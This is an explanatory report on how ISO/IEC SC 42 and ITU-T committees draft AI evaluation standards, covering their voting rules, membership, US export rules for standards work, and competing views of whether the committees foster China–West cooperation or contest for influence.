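# International standards committees as a venue for China–West cooperation on AI evaluation

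## How the committees work and who sits in them

International standards committees write technical documents that companies, testing laboratories and regulators in many countries can all use. Chinese and Western experts meet to work on artificial intelligence (AI) standards in two such venues. One is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The other is ITU-T, the standardization sector of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Experts in both now write documents on AI evaluation, which means testing a model or system to measure what it can do, how reliably it does it, and how it behaves under attack or misuse.

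Government testing bodies cooperate through a separate group that does not include China. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members founded the group in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The British government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

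The network's members have run joint testing exercises and also write guidance on methods. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed a first best-practice document for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test other people's models. It covers how to define the purpose of an evaluation, choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), keep results comparable when settings and scoring differ, and draw out a model's full capabilities, as well as what logs to keep. A standards committee could take up all of these topics. But no Chinese institution appears in AISI's description of the network's 2026 programme, so a government that wanted to test a model jointly with a Chinese state body would have to arrange that outside the network.

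China votes in the standards committees. Some commentators expect committee work to produce a shared practice of testing AI. Others see the committees mainly as a place to compete for influence, and a third group thinks they are the wrong instrument for the most capable models. Each position rests partly on the committees' procedures, which determine who may propose a document, who writes it, and how much agreement it needs to become an international standard.

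### What a standard is

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) follows Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann in sorting AI standards into five types by purpose. Foundational and terminology standards define terms, as SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI concepts. Process and management standards set out how an organisation should run its work, the best-known being ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. Measurement standards define a quantity and how to calculate it, such as the performance of a machine learning model on a given task. Product testing and performance standards set out how to test a system and sometimes the level it must reach. Interface and networking standards let products from different makers work together, as mobile phones do on a 5G network.

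Evaluation falls under measurement and product testing, which Fort groups together because they overlap so much in the safety of advanced models. As of 2024, the standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and had begun to move towards management processes. They still had more to do on measurement and testing.

Fort also considers which countries should write which type of standard, and rates a committee with global membership, such as SC 42, high on legitimacy but low on expertise and on its ability to keep up with the technology. Fort would give testing standards to the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, a group of like-minded governments without China, because such standards reflect shared values and a shared tolerance for risk. For a group that includes both the United States and China, Fort suggests process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. However,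 Fort's example of a standard for the like-minded group is safety thresholds, which are the hardest to agree on. Countries can more easily agree on how to run a test and report the result, even if they disagree about which result is good enough.

International standards are voluntary, but they gain legal force when legislators or regulators refer to them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives them a special status. National standards bodies may republish an ISO or IEC text as a national standard, which is one way it can reach testers in China or Europe. ISO and IEC keep most of their standards behind a paywall because they finance themselves partly by selling them.

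### From proposal to publication in ISO and IEC

The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the manual for all ISO and IEC technical work, sets out the procedure. ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology each had their own supplement until 5 October 2026, when a single edition replaced them all, as the committee's newsletter had announced (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

In a joint subcommittee such as SC 42, each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. It votes through its national body, which is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. A national body that joins as a participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. One that joins as an observer, or O-member, may receive documents, comment and attend meetings. P-members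 that stop voting, or that neither attend meetings nor appoint experts, can become observers.

A document starts as a new work item proposal, which can come from any national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, or an outside organisation in category A liaison. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, the ITU and MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, among SC 42's category A liaisons. P-members have twelve weeks to vote on a proposal, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the approving members must also name experts who will do the work.

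A working group writes the drafts. P-members and liaison organisations appoint its members, who are experts and mostly act in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. A convenor chairs the group, and a project editor is responsible for the text of each document. Both must set aside any national position, though outsiders can hardly check whether they do. When the group agrees on a working draft, the secretariat circulates it to the whole subcommittee as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every comment.

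The committee usually doesn't vote at this point. The chair decides whether the P-members have reached consensus, which the ISO/IEC rules define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". If an important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the objectors have no veto. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle whether the draft moves on. The chair therefore has real discretion, and can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree.

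The next stage is the enquiry, a twelve-week vote open to every national body in the two organisations, including those that do not belong to SC 42. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted, so a country that dislikes a text for political reasons has to find a technical argument against it. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a revised text, the final draft, usually faces a second vote of six weeks under the same two conditions, after which only obvious editorial errors can be corrected. At their default lengths, the ballots and the comment period add up to 38 weeks, excluding drafting time.

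SC 42 had 49 P-members at its last published count. If all 49 voted and no other country did, 33 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but 13 against would defeat the draft under the second. A national body that wanted to stop a testing standard would need a dozen others to vote with it. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a draft alone.

Some SC 42 documents skip part of this process. They are either Technical Specifications, usually published because the subject is still developing, or Technical Reports, which only provide information.

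| | International Standard | Technical Specification | Technical Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May contain requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote needed to start work | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting |
| Ballots on the text | Enquiry (12 weeks), then usually approval (6 weeks) | One ballot (8 weeks) | One ballot (8 weeks) |
| Vote needed to publish | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting |

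A Technical Specification is also the fallback when a draft standard fails its vote or the experts cannot resolve their technical differences in time. The rules permit competing Technical Specifications that offer different technical solutions, provided that they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. In principle, the same committee could produce one Technical Specification for a Chinese test method and another for a Western one. Each would need two-thirds of the voting members to approve its publication, but the members would not have to agree on a single way to test.

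### How the ITU-T decides

The ITU is an intergovernmental organisation with more than 190 member states, including China and the United States. Companies, research institutes and universities can join its standardization sector for a fee and send people to draft and comment on standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state institute, is active in the sector's work on AI.

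ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations, and like ISO standards they are voluntary unless a law makes them binding. Study groups, each covering one field, write them under a mandate from an assembly of members that meets every four years. Three study groups work on AI testing: SG11 (protocols and test specifications), SG17 (security) and SG21 (multimedia). A study group may set up a focus group, open to non-members of the ITU, to explore a new subject before formal work begins. A focus group cannot adopt Recommendations and can only pass its reports to its parent study group.

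Drafts are approved by one of two routes, and most technical texts take the Alternative Approval Process (AAP). Once a study group considers a text mature, it gives its consent, and the ITU posts the draft online for a four-week "last call" for comments from member states and company members. If no substantive comments arrive, the Recommendation is approved. Otherwise, the editors revise the text, which then goes either to a further three-week review or back to a study group meeting.

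Texts with regulatory or policy implications go through the older Traditional Approval Process, in which only states decide. The ITU first asks member states whether the study group may consider the draft for approval, and at least 70 percent of those that reply must agree. The study group can then approve the text at its next meeting only if no state present opposes it. A single government can hold up a Recommendation this way, which no national body can do alone in SC 42.

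On the ITU's fast route, a test method can become a Recommendation if nobody raises a serious objection during a four-week online review. This is weaker evidence of international agreement than a recorded two-thirds majority, because governments and companies that stay silent may support the text, have no opinion, or never have read it. The lack of objections also depends on who still takes part. Fort reports criticism from the analysts Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise that loose ITU procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some major American companies have left as a result. Fort considers ISO and IEC the more promising home for AI standards, both for this reason and because the ITU sits within the more political setting of the United Nations.

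ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations, but some of their members are government bodies. ANSI is a private non-profit, while SAC is a government agency. The institute that runs China's mirror committee for SC 42 (the national committee that prepares its positions) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China's market regulator also counts the international AI standards whose development China has led, and puts the number at 78 (People's Daily, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). The contrast between a political ITU and a technical ISO is therefore one of degree. Governments vote openly in the ITU, while in ISO a government may back the national body, and how closely it does so varies from country to country.

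### SC 42 and its members

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, resolved to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, and the management boards of ISO and IEC completed their approval the following month, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). At the Beijing meeting, the committee also widened its programme beyond engineering to include societal concerns.

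The secretariat circulates drafts, organises ballots, compiles comments and advises project leaders on procedure. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that the choice of secretariat was hotly contested before it went to ANSI, the American national body. The paper interprets two other decisions as a consolation of sorts for China: holding the first meeting in Beijing and appointing as chair Wael Diab, then a senior director at Huawei. Diab worked for a Chinese company but held the chair under ANSI, which shows how poorly these posts fit a simple count by country.

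He is still chair, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. A new chair should follow, because nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total under the current Directives. ANSI, as secretariat, will nominate the successor, and JTC 1's P-members must approve the nomination by a two-thirds majority. That vote will matter more than most ballots on single documents because the judgement of consensus depends so much on the chair.

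Each of SC 42's standing working groups covers one broad area. SC 42 also shares joint working groups with other ISO and IEC committees, and by 2025 these outnumbered the groups it runs alone. The table lists the five standing groups and the three joint groups closest to evaluation. The convenors' countries come from an officer list (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), except for the first group, where ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) appointed an Irish convenor for 2025 to 2027.

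| Group | Subject | National body of the convenor or convenors |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems, with the software engineering committee | United Kingdom |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing, with the language and terminology committee | France, South Africa |
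| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment (checking and certifying that a product or organisation meets a standard), with ISO's committee on that subject | Switzerland, Australia |

China chairs one of these eight groups, but none of the three that deal most directly with testing. However, a group's leadership is a weak indicator of who does its writing, because any P-member can appoint experts to any group and propose an editor for its own project.

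Membership of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has grown quickly. Ding and colleagues counted 19 full members at the Beijing meeting, including China, the United States, Russia, Germany and the United Kingdom. ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members by December 2020. There were 39 and 26 in August 2024, and the committee reported 49 and 26 in September 2025. All the growth since August 2024 has therefore been in participating members, which have a vote and must use it. The committee says that more than a third of its national bodies are from developing countries. China and the Western countries now have to win over many members that have no leading AI developer of their own and may want different things from a testing standard.

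Chinese and Western delegations still attend the same meetings despite political tension. JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists the United States and the United Kingdom among the participants. SC 42 held its seventeenth plenary in Singapore in April 2026, with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom.

More national bodies can vote on a document than help write it. The committee has more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attend a plenary, half of them online, but work on a new document can start with experts from only five countries. Forty-nine national bodies may then vote on a text that a handful of them wrote. On a subject as specialised as testing AI systems, most will be judging a method their own experts have never used.

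## The view that committees can build shared evaluation practice

The case for using standards committees to bring AI rivals together dates from 2019, when SC 42 was a year old. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019), then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that existing standards bodies could help govern AI across borders without waiting for a new treaty or agency. The paper came out three years before ChatGPT and covered AI standards in general, with evaluation a small part of its argument. That part matters more now, because government testing bodies cooperate without China.

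### From shared seats to comparable results

China and Western countries already have seats on SC 42, so nobody has to negotiate whether China may attend. Cihon preferred existing bodies because companies and campaigners who want new international rules tend to get further when they work with states inside established institutions. If governments later created a specialised AI agency, it could take over the committees' standards.

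Chinese policy has supported this route for years. In a 2018 white paper, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which runs China's mirror committee for SC 42, recommended that China promote universal principles and standards for AI safety. In 2023, the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes this passage in its collection of official statements.

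Premier Li Qiang announced a more specific Action Plan for Global AI Governance on 26 July 2025. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the plan proposes working through the ITU, ISO and IEC, supporting dialogue among national standards bodies, and speeding up work on technical standards for security, industrial application and ethics. ANSI's summary does not mention testing, though a security standard is hard to apply without a test. China also proposed a new global AI cooperation organisation that day, possibly based in Shanghai, so the committees are only one of the channels it is pursuing.

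The ITU has also sought a role in AI testing. In 2018 it set up a focus group on AI for health, whose stated aims included standardised benchmarks for medical algorithms, and in 2025 it held a dialogue on AI testing. Health is a good place to start because hospitals everywhere need to know whether diagnostic systems work, and sharing the results would reveal few national secrets. Cihon nevertheless left the ITU out of the analysis because its work had historically been narrower and focused on telecommunications.

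The next part of the argument is that experts can agree on a test method without handing over a model, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or any results. A method is a written procedure that can specify what to measure, how to choose the test items, how many times to run them and what to report. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe two useful precedents in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with sensors whose type and resolution they had agreed beforehand. In ISO, countries have written cryptography standards together while keeping their own secure systems private. The ISO case is the closer parallel, because a testing standard gives nobody access to another country's territory or laboratories.

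Supporters also expect the meetings themselves to help, because drafting repeatedly brings the same experts together and requires them to agree on what their terms mean. Cihon described standards bodies as places "where opposing perspectives can be reconciled", because anyone who wants to change a text has to give a technical argument, and small changes are often enough to produce a compromise. The finished standards then serve as "a language and practice of communication among research labs".

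Cihon cited environmental and arms control agreements as evidence that modest agreements can grow. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided a framework for the later Montreal Protocol, which countries adopted and enforced worldwide. Cihon wrote that nuclear test ban treaties also grew out of earlier agreement on matters such as definitions and measurement. These are analogies, and Cihon offered no direct evidence that committee work had made rival laboratories or governments trust each other. Cihon also acknowledged that technical reasoning rarely leads to a single standard, and that different versions benefit different companies.

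There is better evidence that the experts can work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the UK as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and has remained so since. Most American papers in the field still had no foreign co-author, and academics can write papers together more easily than national bodies can reach agreement. But the researchers have enough in common to discuss methods.

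The last step is to make results comparable. Suppose a Chinese institute reports that a model refused 95 percent of harmful requests, and a British one reports 90 percent for a different model. Comparing the figures means little unless a reader knows how many requests each institute used, in which languages, how often it repeated them and who judged the answers. If both institutes followed the same method, they could test separately and still interpret each other's results. Cihon called this kind of arrangement partial openness, in which a laboratory tells outsiders something about its practice by publicly committing to a standard, without revealing everything.

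Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which parties work together toward a goal, from coordination, in which they work toward a common goal separately and in parallel. On this view of the committees, experts would collaborate on the text of a standard and then coordinate their testing. Joint exercises between government testing bodies, by contrast, require collaboration throughout.

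### How risky it is to share a test method

Bucknall and colleagues also provide the most detailed assessment of whether rivals can safely cooperate on such work. The paper has 22 authors, all at North American or European institutions, and considers four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden vulnerability in shared software.

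They assess these risks in four areas of work. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including standards. Infrastructure means shared software and computing resources, and evaluation means methods for testing what models can do and how safe they are. They judge cooperation to be less challenging on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, but they do not advise against work on the latter two. The table compares their assessments of the two areas that a testing standard involves.

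| Risk | Shared protocols | Shared evaluation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI capabilities in general | Little risk if the text records established techniques | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a high score on a hard benchmark |
| Helping a rival to catch up | Minimal if both sides already have the knowledge | Real for techniques that draw out a model's best performance, since developers can use them to improve models |
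| Exposing sensitive information | Avoidable, depending on the subject and level of detail | High for tests of cyberattack skills, low for tests of false or biased content |
| Giving an opening for harm | No direct opening, but states and companies may steer the process to their own advantage | Small for jointly written benchmarks, larger for joint tests with access to models and systems |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, leaving its benefits to later research. Still, the reasons behind the ratings are specific enough to apply to a committee's work. A testing standard is a protocol that sets out an evaluation method, so its risk depends on what it covers and in how much detail.

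A standard for reporting the number of test runs, or for checking whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data, would carry little risk. Bucknall and colleagues suggest work of this kind because leaked questions inflate scores, which is a problem for everyone who relies on benchmarks. They also see a particular benefit in testing models in many languages, which takes linguistic and cultural knowledge that no single country has. A standard for getting the most out of a model on a cyberattack task would be much riskier. It could reveal what a government knows about its own vulnerabilities, and it would give anyone trying to build a cyberattack capability a way to measure progress.

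The argument for committees is therefore strongest for general testing practice and weakest for tests of the dangerous capabilities that most concern the government testing bodies. Fort would limit all work on testing standards to like-minded countries. The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues support that limit for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they give little reason to exclude China from work on sampling, repetition or reporting.

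Bucknall and colleagues see one disadvantage in protocols. Because protocols are negotiated, unlike pure research, politics can take over the process and lower its scientific quality. Their example is ITU standards that Chinese participants promoted and that China could then impose on foreign companies in its market. They consider such misuse the exception and judge that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

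### The American export rule for standards work

American experts also need to know that they can legally discuss technology with the Chinese companies on these committees. US export controls restrict the transfer of technology and software as well as goods, and explaining a technical method at a meeting can count as a transfer. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. If a listed company sends an engineer to a working group, an American participant has to consider whether speaking freely might break the law.

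The problem arose in May 2019, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the list. Six days later, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei. When BIS published the current rule in the Federal Register (2024), it described what had happened since.

In June 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the temporary licence with a rule that let companies release certain low-level technology to Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List when working in standards organisations. The rule did not cover other companies on the list. American firms stopped sharing information in committees where those companies took part, and standards bodies came to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet.

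A second rule, in September 2022, covered every organisation that BIS had listed under the main Entity List provision and also allowed the release of some encryption technology. But BIS had added more than 400 entities under other provisions since June 2020, so companies still had to check who was attending and under which provision each had been listed. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed party might be present.

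The third rule, which took effect on 18 July 2024, dropped the distinction between recipients. Technology and software released for standards work fall outside the export regulations, whichever listed organisation receives them, on two conditions. The item must be low-level, meaning it is absent from the control list, is listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to a specified group of encryption items. The work must also concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. A standard that is sold, as most ISO and IEC texts are, counts as published if anyone interested can buy it.

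The 2024 rule also covers work after publication, including conformity assessment. This is useful for evaluation because testers often discover what a method leaves unclear only when they try to apply it. However, more tightly controlled technology still requires a licence. Under the rule, an American expert could discuss most general testing practice, but would need legal advice before explaining a sensitive technique for testing dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues draw roughly the same limit on grounds of risk.

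The provision was still in the official regulations on 11 June 2025, under the title used in BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*. An unofficial copy, CustomsMobile's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, listed a section with the same title in January 2026, so the provision had remained in place for nearly a year of the second Trump administration. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while the bureau invited comments. BIS could still revise it.

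The rule no longer depends on who is listed, which matters because listings can affect major Chinese AI developers. Huawei, which develops AI models as well as telecommunications equipment, has been on the Entity List since 2019. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known model developers, was nearly added. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

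In June 2026 the US government put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the Entity List (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). On 24 November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to the Entity List over suspected diversion of AI chips to China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names the subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, among the seven firms added, but not Alibaba itself. The Entity List changes often, but as long as the 2024 rule stands, a new listing would not by itself stop American experts from discussing an ordinary test method with the listed company's engineers.

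BIS wrote the rule for competitive reasons, not to promote cooperation with China. It concluded that the United States would lose more by giving up its leading position in standards than by letting listed companies see some low-level technology. A government that came to see less advantage in taking part in standards work could restrict that access again.

### From a common text to common practice

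The argument is weakest on what happens after a standard is published. Two laboratories can accept the same standard and still test differently, because it is voluntary and its wording may leave important choices open.

Those choices have large effects in AI evaluation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe evaluation as an immature science and point out that changes to the prompts can significantly alter a system's score on a benchmark. If a standard required only "appropriate prompts", laboratories could choose different prompts and get different results. A standard that fixed the exact prompts would make results easier to compare, but it might suit one model better than another and would soon be out of date. As a compromise, testers could choose their own prompts and publish them. The results might not be strictly comparable, but others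 could repeat the tests and see why the results differed.

Even identical procedures would not settle what a result means. Scholefield and colleagues give the example of a model that answers biology questions well but may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Chinese and Western testers could agree on such a model's score but still disagree about how dangerous it is.

Cihon addresses the problem of voluntary adoption by starting with incentives. Some standards, such as the protocols that let phones connect, spread by themselves because each user gains when others adopt them. Others, such as pollution standards, impose costs on those who comply and need a regulator, a customer or a certifier to enforce them. Evaluation standards have features of both. A developer gains if foreign customers accept its test results without repeating the tests, but it loses if a demanding test makes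 its model look worse than a competitor's.

For standards that need enforcement, Cihon relied on pressure from outside the committee. Governments can apply it through regulations and trade rules, or by requiring a standard in the software they buy. Large companies can demand compliance from suppliers, and firms may adopt a standard to reduce their legal liability or insurance costs. Once a large market makes a standard compulsory, multinationals have a reason to lobby for the same rule elsewhere so that local competitors face the same costs. DuPont did this when it pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them.

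Older standards offer some support for this view. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Cihon also found that Alibaba and Tencent had adopted ISO data security standards, as had Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Chinese and American companies have therefore already accepted the same international standards in a sensitive field. The environmental management standard ISO 14001 had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certifying a single facility could cost over $100,000.

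But both are management standards. A certificate shows that an auditor found the required procedures in place, and two certified companies may still measure the same thing differently. The figures are good evidence that rivals can adopt the same standard, but much weaker evidence that their test results would match. Laboratories on both sides could check this more directly by applying one written method to a model whose weights anyone can download and comparing their scores. Neither side would need access to anything private.

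Cihon also accepted that outside pressure has limits. The further an activity is from an ordinary sale, the less customers and regulators can do to spread a standard for it. A company buying a customer service system can ask for a test report in the contract, but no customer is involved when a developer tests an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. A standard for that work would need a regulator's backing or the developers' own commitment.

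In 2019 there was little sign of such commitment. Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that mirrors SC 42, and none had joined its British counterpart. Cihon urged the leading laboratories to take part, and suggested that some standards might do better if developed elsewhere first and then transferred to an international body. In that case some testers would already use a method before the committee adopted it as a standard, and the committee's task would be to spread it.

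## The view that standards work is a contest for influence

Cihon wanted more of the leading laboratories to join standards committees. Other writers focus on which country gains from taking part. They regard a standard as an economic and political asset because the country whose companies and officials write it gets one that suits its own products and laws, while foreign competitors pay to adapt. Delegations that held this view might distrust a test method simply because a rival had drafted it.

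### The commercial and political stakes

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Both authors are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk previously advised the State Department on relations with China.

The argument for this view starts from Chinese domestic rules. A company that offers a generative model to the public in China must ensure it reflects "core socialist values" and list it in a public algorithm registry before launch. Under the security requirement TC260-003, developers must sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sampled items contain "illegal and negative" information. Chinese companies already build their models to satisfy these rules because they need the home market.

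If a third country adopted similar rules, Chinese products would already comply. An American developer could leave the market to Chinese competitors, comply and accept the damage to its reputation, or build a separate version for that country with its own data filtering and compliance reviews. Wong and Fedasiuk compare this with Google's experience in China, where the company offered a censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. They expect generative AI to be harder to adapt, because a list of links is easier to filter than the unpredictable output of a large model.

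On this view, countries can also gain influence over AI evaluation by shaping what gets tested. CAICT, a Chinese state institute, has issued an AI safety benchmark with a "content safety" category. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, the category covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. An international standard could list content safety as something to measure and let each country define it. Every delegation might accept that wording, but a regulator could still use it to fail a foreign model for political reasons.

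Wong and Fedasiuk see three routes by which Chinese rules could spread: international standards bodies, agreements with other countries and regions, and infrastructure exports. They consider infrastructure the most consequential. By their count, Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for over $22 billion of telecom networks, surveillance systems and similar projects in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that uses Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules for convenience.

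Wong and Fedasiuk have thinner evidence on the committees. They cite a Chinese government report that in 2025 Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC, and that Chinese organisations tried to lead work on 285 international standards. These figures cover all technologies, and Wong and Fedasiuk say only that many of the proposals relate to AI and the internet. They also acknowledge a debate about whether such numbers reflect real skill or a drive for volume. None of the domestic rules they describe came out of SC 42, so they show why Washington might fear Chinese influence there more than they show that China has used the committee in this way.

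### How the Chinese state organises standards work

In 2025 Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, described how the Chinese state directs standards work. SAC, which sits under the country's market regulator, coordinates strategy, approves projects and represents China in ISO and IEC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, to which CESI belongs, represents China in the ITU. Central and regional governments reportedly pay companies that lead in developing standards. In the United States and the European Union, industry and non-governmental organisations usually take the lead.

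Companies still do much of the drafting in China. A 2018 change to the standardisation law gave legal status to standards written by industry associations, and Clingendael reports that private-sector experts now do much of the work on national standards too, while state institutions keep formal leadership. Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes Chinese work on AI standards as enterprise-led and state-guided. A Chinese engineer in an SC 42 working group may therefore be pursuing an employer's interests, a ministry's, or both, and foreign colleagues often won't be able to tell which.

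Clingendael expects Chinese influence to grow gradually. By September 2019, China had signed 90 agreements on standards cooperation with 52 countries and regions. A country that builds its railways or networks to Chinese specifications has a reason to support those specifications when they come before an international committee. China would then gain votes without replacing the existing organisations.

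The figures that Clingendael compiled for ISO as a whole, covering all subjects as of March 2025, show how far China has come.

| Country | ISO committees it takes part in | ISO secretariats it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |

China takes part in more committees than any other country in the table. It ranks third for secretariats, just behind the United States, although Clingendael's text places it second. It has risen quickly since 2021, when it took part in 668 committees and ranked sixth for secretariats, with 69, behind the five other countries in the table (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*).

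The same figures can support a Chinese grievance. The five other countries together still hold 468 secretariats, more than five times as many as China, and they held most of the leading posts when China began to take standards seriously. Zhu writes that China sees AI as a field where it could become a "norm-maker rather than a norm-taker". Chinese officials now speak as if this were happening. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026), a report for a Chinese science newspaper, describes the country as moving from actively participating in international AI standards to leading them.

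Chinese experts have a similar concern about evaluation. In December 2025, Yang Lei of CESI told the Chinese mirror committee that many of the country's AI models had relied on foreign chips and models, and that its testing methods had also come from abroad. He expected China to move to a "closed-loop" system in which domestic suppliers provide the chips, models, testing and evaluation. His remarks appear in SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The European Commission and European standards bodies help fund the project that produced the report so that they can follow Chinese standards work. A country that wants its own testing methods could use SC 42 to spread them abroad, or it could lose interest in agreeing on a common method.

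### American and European policy

The Trump administration also treats international standards as a contest with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, objects that the plan's diplomacy only opposes China and offers no international agenda of its own.

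The Commerce Department had already reorganised its testing body along these lines. In June 2025, it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and asked it to work with its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI also represents the United States in the government testing network, so the same small agency develops test methods with allies and is supposed to keep the United States ahead of China in the committees.

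In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public comments and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. One of the subjects is AI testing and evaluation. A good early draft can influence the final text, so the project may do more for American influence than any general promise to oppose China. In February 2026, NIST's CAISI announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One of the initiative's aims is American leadership in international standards bodies.

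Wong and Fedasiuk nevertheless think the administration is giving ground by treating multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to American innovation when it should be competing in them. Basu describes a wider retreat that includes staff and budget cuts in the State Department's cyber diplomacy and, at the start of 2026, withdrawal from groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition. SC 42 is partly protected from such decisions because ANSI, a private organisation, holds both the American seat and the secretariat.

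The European Commission took a similar view earlier, in its standardisation strategy of February 2022. It linked Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty to its success in international standards bodies, and warned that other countries were pursuing standards more assertively. It set up a high-level forum to agree on priorities and planned to coordinate European positions abroad more closely. The Commission also proposed giving Europe's national standards bodies the decisive say over standards that it requests from European standards organisations. It was worried about the influence of large foreign companies, including American ones, in those organisations.

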